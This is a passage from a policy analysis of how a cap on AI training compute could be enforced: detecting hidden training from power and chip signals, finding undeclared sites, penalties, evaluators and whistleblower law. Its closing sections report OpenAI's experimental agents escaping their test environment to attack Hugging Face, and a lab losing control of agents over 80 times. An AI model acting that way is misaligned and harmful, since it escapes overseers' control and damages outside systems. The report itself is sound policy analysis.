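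Kimpson and colleagues mainly used a more flexible method, which lets the enforcer stop at any time instead of waiting for the end of the day. The program keeps a running score that starts at 1. It compares each new window with 5,000 clean ones and multiplies the score by up to about 35 if the window looks more like training than all of them, or by as little as a half if it looks completely ordinary. The alarm sounds when the score passes 1,000. This can take as few as two very suspicious windows, so an obvious run might trigger the alarm within ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated clean days, the method raised three false alarms, which is consistent with its target rate of 0.1%.

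Suppose an enforcer meters 100 sites for a year, and one of them secretly trains for 60 days without disguising it. If the enforcer restarts the score every day, the two approaches compare roughly as follows:

| | Alarm on every flagged window | Alarm on the day's combined score |
|---|---|---|
| One clean site | About 3 false alarms a day | 1 false alarm in about 3 years |
| All 100 sites over the year | About 105,000 false alarms | About 36 false alarms |
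| The site that trained | About 16,600 true alarms | About 60 true alarms |

About six in seven alarms would be false with single windows, whereas most would be true with daily scores, and the true ones would all come from the same site. Restarting the score matters because ordinary windows keep lowering it. After months of honest work, it would be so low that even an obvious undeclared run would take much longer to set off the alarm.

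Combining windows also helps detect disguised runs. Runs using the best disguise escaped detection in most individual windows, but the combined score detected 87% of them within a day. Watching for a week would catch few of the rest. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the score didn't tend to grow, so this method would miss them however long it ran.

Real false alarms may also be much less random than simulated ones. An A100's power-management system can produce a slow rhythm, and so can large batches of ordinary requests. A site with a persistent rhythm would trigger the alarm day after day, and combining windows would only make the false detection look more certain. The enforcer could keep a list of each site's known rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who learned what was on the list could exploit it. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for the training logs, but it is far from proof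 of a breach.

These numbers are still useful. As recently as April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor on one chip picks up a much clearer signal than a meter on the whole building. The cheapest option is to use the counters that Nvidia chips already have for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. In the June study, Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy.

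They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. It reliably detected disguises it had been trained on, but detection fell to between 43% and 87% for new ones designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, but the largest group tested had only eight chips.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If that rate applies to each 30-second window, one chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day, so this method needs to combine results from multiple windows even more than the site meter does.

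A suspect who owns the machine can make its software report false readings, as with the chips' FLOP counters. A cloud provider monitoring a customer doesn't have this problem if the customer can't control the underlying system. The method therefore works better for providers' reports than for inspections of a developer's own data centre, unless the chips can sign their readings securely.

With a separate probe, a verifier can detect training without trusting the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. The hardest of four disguises cut detection to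 between 48% and 88%, but adding a rule to check for the weight update raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Both classifiers have to learn what training looks like. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson instead recorded the work the operator had declared and used a monitor to flag anything that didn't match. The study collected 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200, covering idle time, serving, training and five kinds of disguised training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden among ordinary requests, including some that lasted only five seconds, and usually did so within about three seconds.

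The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a chip would raise nearly three a day, and an enforcer watching a sample of 1,000 chips would get about 2,700 a day. The true rate could be very different, because less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours was serving and the rest was idle time.

| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Detection without a disguise | Detection of the hardest disguise |
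|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site power meter | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of windows | 27% of windows, or 87% of runs after a day |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own counters | Up to eight Nvidia chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe and reference recording | One H200 | At least 99.9% of windows | At least 99.9% of windows |

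The result in the bottom row looks best, but that test didn't include the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. The method also depends on a trustworthy reference recording, which the enforcer has to make on the operator's chips while the operator controls what those chips run.

Some mistakes in the reference are easy to notice. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, so an inspector would soon realise that something was wrong. Mistakes that don't cause extra alarms are more dangerous. The monitor sets its alarm level just above the scores of most of the declared work, so the level rises if training gets into the recordings used to set it. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms and still recognised ordinary,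 undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

Kimpson recommends that the enforcer witness the recording, spread it over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. A domestic regulator is well placed to do this because it can make access for these recordings a condition of a licence. But the reference must also include everything the operator is allowed to run. The study's operator served one model, whereas a real operator may serve dozens and change them every few weeks.

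Classifiers also make mistakes on unfamiliar workloads. When Kimpson tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings, one labelled every window of prompt processing as training. The other labelled most of the prompt processing correctly but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

### Clusters, chips and workloads still to test

No study has tried these detectors on a full-size cluster. The 100 MW cluster shows that power swings do occur at that scale, but Kimpson and colleagues had to take their model of training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which notes that measurements from the newest data centres are not public. They built their own model of serving and haven't compared it with real recordings. This matters because the false-alarm rate depends on what honest serving looks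 like.

The detector can also miss a hidden training run that is mixed with other workloads. In the simulation, it found hidden runs that used as little as 20% of a site's AI power. The forbidden run in the example accounts would use only 6.4% of the site's AI power if the whole fleet were at one site and the run lasted a quarter. Metering smaller groups of machines would make the run easier to detect, but the enforcer would need many more meters.

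The June study's results for new types of chip are fairly encouraging. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight types of chip and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4% on ordinary workloads. However, all nine were Nvidia chips, and none of these studies tested Google's chips or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious gap because generating rollouts looks much like serving customers, which is also a problem for limits on network links. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed the stages of reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating rollouts took 49% of the time, or 58% when the answers were long.

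None of the four detection studies included reinforcement learning. A probe might still detect the weight updates if the same chips also generate the rollouts. But if the developer generates rollouts on one cluster and updates the weights on another, the rollout cluster could look like an ordinary serving cluster even though its work counts towards the cap.

### Finding sites nobody declared

A meter is no use at a data centre the enforcer doesn't know about. But a large site leaves records with many organisations, and a government can require most of them to hand those records over.

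Chip sales are the best place to start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends collecting several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors. Customs declarations would help in the United States, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. A government with subpoena power should be able to trace a larger share of the chips in its own country. It would need to, because about 7,900 of the example chips can reach 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is less than 0.2% of the number Epoch couldn't trace.

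Ownership of AI chips is at least concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An enforcer could ask each company where its chips are and compare the answer with what the company has bought.

Building a data centre also creates records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, which is often a good guide to how much power the site will use. A developer could avoid the electricity company by generating its own power with gas turbines, but those need an air-quality permit too. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment.

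Satellite images can then show what is there. Epoch looks for a combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Thermal images can show whether a site is running, and DataCentreNews UK reports that the company SatVu can take them by day or night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. For a domestic enforcer, images are mainly a cheap way to decide where to send an inspector.

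### How large a site must be to stand out

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that outsiders can usually find a site with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 MW, if nobody has tried to hide it. Such a site fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or other large equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

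Whether that is good enough depends on the cap:

| Chips | Power | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Likely to stand out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days | No |

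At a cap of 10^26 FLOP, any single site that could exceed the cap within a year is close to the size that stands out. At 10^25, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in under ten months and look like any other commercial building. The 10 MW figure is rather uncertain because it comes from a single open analysis of satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones.

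Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre uses a lot of power around the clock, but so do paper mills, smelters and the 137 American cryptocurrency mines that *How to Catch a GPU* mentions. The list of customers that draw at least 10 MW is probably short enough for an enforcer to check each one, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would add millions of customers.

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding. *How to Catch a GPU* says that deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The easiest hiding place may be inside a data centre that the enforcer already knows about, because the substation and cooling equipment outside would look normal. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing buildings with their design plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

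### What Epoch AI's tracking shows

Epoch AI's data-centre project gives some idea of how much a small group can find without legal powers. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44% of capacity. On 3 December, the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%.

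The researchers sometimes find sites they weren't looking for. While searching for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. They can also estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment, and their estimate for a Google building in Omaha almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

The estimates are usually less precise. Epoch expects 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a company declared 500,000 chips at a site but had 600,000, the images probably wouldn't reveal it, and the extra 100,000 would be enough to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Detecting a discrepancy of that size still requires an inspector who can count the machines.

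The 54% outside Epoch's 46% figure is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch concentrates on the largest and newest sites and says that many below 100 MW are missing. But Epoch learns about most sites from company announcements, news reports and earlier databases, so its success is weak evidence that it could find a site whose owner wanted to keep it secret. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

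Even when Epoch knows exactly where a data centre is, it often can't tell which AI company is using the site, because rental agreements are usually secret. An enforcer could subpoena those agreements and then ask the tenant what it was running.

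## Auditors, whistleblowers and penalties for false reports

Finding a forbidden run deters developers only if the penalty costs them more than the run is worth. No American law caps training compute yet, so lawmakers would have to choose the penalty for breaking a cap. Most of the penalties they have written for AI developers so far are far too small to deter them.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

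Economists usually state the condition for deterrence like this:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the enforcer discovers and proves the breach, F is the fine, and G is the extra profit the developer expects from breaking the cap.

Suppose a training run costs $200 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 100 million hours on the example chips, or 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 44% over a cap of 10^26. If the penalty were SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, one violation would add only 0.5% to the cost of the run, even if detection were certain. A prosecutor could charge the breach, the false report and any missing documents separately, but it would take 200 violations to match the cost of training.

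The fine should also be compared with the profit a developer expects from breaking the cap, not with the cost of the run. If the developer expects to earn an extra $500 million and has a 50% chance of escaping detection, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to deter it. If its chance of escaping is 90%, the fine has to exceed $5 billion. Nobody can calculate the extra profit reliably in advance, and deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate, which could be enormous if it thinks the best model will win most of the market.

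An order to delete the model changes the condition, because the developer then loses the profit as well as the money it spent on training. If C is the cost of training and the order comes before the model has earned anything, breaking the cap is a bad bet when:

p > G / (G + C + F)

With a $200 million run and an expected extra profit of $500 million, different penalties require these chances of detection:

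| Penalty | Fine in this example | Chance needed if the developer keeps the model | Chance needed if it must delete the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum | $1 million | Even 100% is too low | 71% |
| SB 1047, first violation (10% of compute cost) | $20 million | Even 100% is too low | 69% |
| SB 1047, later violation (30%) | $60 million | Even 100% is too low | 66% |
| 3% of a $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 83% | 38% |
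| 10% of a $20 billion turnover (hypothetical) | $2 billion | 25% | 19% |

### Fines, prison and deletion

The SB 1047 rows make that bill look stronger than it was, because its percentage-based penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. A developer that exceeded a limit without causing either would have owed nothing under that clause. A cap is meant to prevent harm before it happens, so a law enforcing one would have to penalize the breach itself.

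Fines based on turnover, like those in the EU's AI Act, grow with the company and are the only existing fines in the table that could deter this developer without a deletion order. They work less well against a start-up that has raised billions but sells little. Three per cent of a $100 million turnover is $3 million, and the Act's alternative maximum of €15 million is still small compared with the $200 million cost of a training run. A law imposing a cap could base the fine on turnover or compute spending, whichever is larger.

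Criminal liability can reach executives personally, because a company can't serve a prison sentence for them. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify financial reports personally, and wilfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years. A signed attestation of training compute could follow the same model. The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on for its AI survey, sets a maximum of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine for wilfully failing to comply with a demand for information.

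False reports are hard to prosecute because the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer knew the figure was false. An officer who relied on a spreadsheet from the engineering team has a decent defence. The itemised reports described earlier would help, since an officer is less likely to be honestly mistaken about whether 50,000 chips ran for an extra month.

Orders to delete a model have some precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But deletion only works well if it happens early. Once a developer has released the weights, other people have copies, and even an unreleased model may already have generated training data for its successor. The staff also remember what they learned. An order to stop training avoids these problems, but the enforcer has little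 time to issue one. On 50,000 chips, the example run would take 83 days and pass the cap about 25 days before the end.

Severe penalties can also discourage developers from reporting honest mistakes. The rules should encourage a developer that discovers it has accidentally reached 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP to tell the enforcer. If the penalty is the same as for a deliberate run at 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer has a strong incentive to keep quiet. The fine should probably rise with the size of the excess and be much lower for a developer that promptly reports its own breach.

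### What tax returns suggest about self-reporting

No one has data on how honestly developers would report under a cap, but tax authorities have studied a similar problem for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits random samples of tax returns to estimate how much income people fail to report. Its projections for the 2022 tax year, published in 2024, give these rates of misreporting:

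| What the IRS receives from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and tax withheld in advance | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, no withholding | Interest, dividends | 6% |
| Some reports | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' business income | 55% |

Comparing wages with business income exaggerates the effect of reporting, because employers also deduct the tax before workers get their pay. The second row better fits a developer that rents its chips, since a cloud provider can report usage but can't withhold anything. A developer with its own data centre is closer to the last row.

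Some of the gap probably reflects who the taxpayers are, since people who want to hide income may choose work that pays in cash. But an experiment in Denmark suggests that third-party reporting itself also reduces cheating. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Saez and colleagues sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. The letters made people declare more of the income that only they knew about, but had no noticeable effect on income that a third party had already reported, where there was hardly any cheating left to deter.

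The levels in the table shouldn't be applied to AI developers. A sole trader can leave out a cash payment without telling anyone, whereas a developer that falsifies its report of a training run needs the cooperation of engineers, managers and perhaps lawyers. But the developer may also have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The IRS can learn how common cheating is by auditing thousands of returns at random. An enforcer with five or ten developers can't do that, but it could audit all of them every year. Like taxpayers, developers seem likely to report much more accurately when they know that the authority has a second set of records.

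### The pollution audits in Gujarat

An honest auditor could supply that second set of records. The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a test of an alternative.

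They worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial in 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

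Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass but still plausible. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The legal limits were the same for both groups, so more truthful reports seem to have been enough to change the factories' behaviour.

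The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most. This matters for a compute cap because some of them would be much easier to copy than others. A central fund is easy to set up. Random assignment is less useful with a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen qualified evaluators, who would expect to meet the same companies again and might hope to work for them. Repeat measurements are harder still, because nobody can measure a finished training run again the way an engineer can return to a chimney a week later and take another sample. A second team could only recheck the logs, so those have to be in a form the developer can't alter.

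The Gujarat auditors also measured something simpler than training compute. Because people dispute which operations belong in a FLOP total, a friendly auditor has more ways to help a client without lying.

### Who should check the developers

Letting developers hire and pay their own evaluators recreates the old Gujarat system. Anthropic recognised part of this problem in its June 2026 legislative framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would require each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would publish a review of the developer's own tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent companies from picking the most lenient one ("evaluator shopping"). The framework also includes civil penalties for false statements.

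In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.

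In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that all frontier companies would have to give these evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to safety practices and risk controls. Separately, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei argues that this should be compulsory because a single company's defection could endanger the public even if every other company behaved well. He runs Anthropic, which would have to comply, and others in the industry may suspect his motives, but his argument doesn't depend on trusting the company.

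The great advantage of embedded evaluators for a compute cap is that, if they can see the cluster's job queue, they could notice a run approaching the cap while there was still time to stop it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, but the reasoning applies even more strongly to compute.

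Voluntary arrangements so far show what a law would have to add. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic lists compute and training details among the things it won't publish because they are commercially sensitive, and instead offers evaluators deep access to its information. An enforcer would want roughly that access, but Anthropic also controls what the evaluators can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had happened.

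Redacting secrets from what the public sees is reasonable if they would help competitors. But the government could not enforce a cap if the same information were redacted from what it receives, so the law would have to let evaluators send FLOP totals and logs directly to the government.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's power to revoke that authority is the most serious of these problems for a cap, but a statute could fix it. The social ties are harder to fix because few people understand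 frontier training well and most of them know each other. Rotating the evaluators and having a second team recheck a random sample of their work would help.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements give them less than employee-level access. Because the pledge was voluntary, OpenAI could fall short of it without breaking the law.

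The most promising combination is an evaluator who works inside the company but is paid by the state. The state would also assign the evaluator, as under AB 1, and could replace them. Ten evaluators at each of five developers, at an assumed $400,000 a year each, would cost $20 million a year, only a tenth of the cost of the example run. A levy on developers could cover this, as long as no developer's payment depended on which evaluator it got.

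Even a skilled evaluator sees only the parts of the company that staff reveal. Amodei's proposal, as Stanton describes it, covers safety practices and risk controls. To check compliance with a compute cap, evaluators would also need chip purchase records, cloud contracts and the right to visit any site, including those of subsidiaries. Otherwise the company could carry out a forbidden training run where evaluators wouldn't see it.

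### What employees know

A criminal case needs evidence that a false report was made knowingly, and employees can provide it. A power meter can show that chips are training, and a log can show for how long, but neither can show that a manager asked an engineer to label the job as a physics simulation. Employees may also know that two supposedly separate runs were really one, that a subsidiary's cluster belongs to the same project, or that someone lowered the utilisation figure the day before the report was due.

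A large training run is difficult to hide from staff. Suppose 30 people know enough to recognise a breach, and each has an independent 3% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 60%, rising to 95% with 100 people. These figures are illustrative and probably optimistic, because colleagues share the same loyalties, often own stock in the company, and may each take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A company can also divide the work so that few people see the total compute used.

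Rewards could persuade employees to report violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same percentages of a $600 million fine would come to between $60 million and $180 million, which might well exceed the value of an engineer's shares. Under SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000, and the case would not meet the SEC's threshold. Low fines therefore make violations less likely to be detected, as well as less expensive when they are.

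### Whether the law protects someone who reports a harmless breach

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is generally lawful today, so these laws may not protect an engineer who tells the government that an employer has done it. Tech Policy Press describes how these laws failed to help AI employees who wanted to warn the public, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet.

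If California passed a law capping training compute, its general whistleblower statute would protect an employee who reasonably believed the company had broken that law and reported this to the government or a supervisor. The employee wouldn't have to show that the breach had hurt anyone. SB 53's protections would add less, because they cover only safety staff who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A breach of a separate compute law that had caused no harm might not qualify as either.

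A limit that companies agreed on voluntarily would be weaker still, because an employee who reported a breach might have no protection unless the limit appeared in the safety framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues that federal protection should cover reports that a company has broken its own safety and security protocols, which would close this gap.

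The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a federal bill to protect AI employees who report dangers or violations of federal law. It would work well for a federal cap, where a breach would count as a violation whether or not it did any damage. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave people who report violations of state AI law unprotected, which would include those who report breaches of a state cap. They warn that it could also leave out evaluators whom a company contracts to test its models.

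The second gap would affect embedded evaluators directly. The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, but someone who works for an evaluation firm may be neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer. AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, suggests amending the bill to cover anyone who has access to a system under a written agreement, and to protect employees who refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal. For a cap, protecting refusals could be even more useful than protecting reports, since an engineer who refuses to start a run that would exceed the cap prevents the breach.

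Many AI employees in the United States depend on their employer for a visa. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that the employer can retaliate by withdrawing its sponsorship, and that courts can't always act in time to prevent the harm. An award of back pay two years later would do little for an engineer who has had to leave the country.

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes such laws as cheap for industry and easy to enforce, which makes them a promising first step. But they aren't enough to enforce a cap on their own, because nobody can count on a particular employee to speak up before a particular training run ends.

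### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusations under SB 53, based on OpenAI's own documents. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Developers accused of exceeding a FLOP limit could use the same defence if the counting rules were vague.

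In September the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can make this sort of complaint because they know which documents should exist, but they would not know this for a training run that a developer never announced.

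In July, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. On 4 August, several states complained in a letter to the company, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that it had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment really was isolated. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack, which State Senator Scott Wiener called a mistake. OpenAI had earlier opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

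California Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to end the practices and the nuisance, restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

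OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. He also said that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful business practice, so it would apply to a developer that broke a state compute cap. But the penalty depends on how many violations a court counts. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, which had made misleading statements to very large numbers of doctors and patients in marketing pelvic mesh. A hidden training run has no such audience, and if a court counted one run and four false quarterly reports as five violations, the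 penalty would be $12,500 per defendant. Making the developer surrender its profits could yield far more, if the state could show which profits came from the extra compute. A nuisance claim would be even harder without harm or danger to the public.

According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. An honest report from OpenAI before then would have been wrong, and penalties for lying would not have corrected it. A developer could lose track of compute in a similar way if its agents can start jobs on its clusters. The enforcer should therefore require developers to monitor their own compute totals and penalise those that fail to, even when nobody lied.

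When Bonta's investigators asked, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The difference is a strong argument for subpoenas over voluntary disclosure. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

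Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later, still without the records it wanted. In 47 days, the 50,000-chip example cluster performs about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, or four-fifths of the cap. An enforcer that had to argue that long over documents would usually get them after the run had ended, so a cap would need a licence condition that gives the enforcer the logs on demand and lets it suspend training if the developer refuses.
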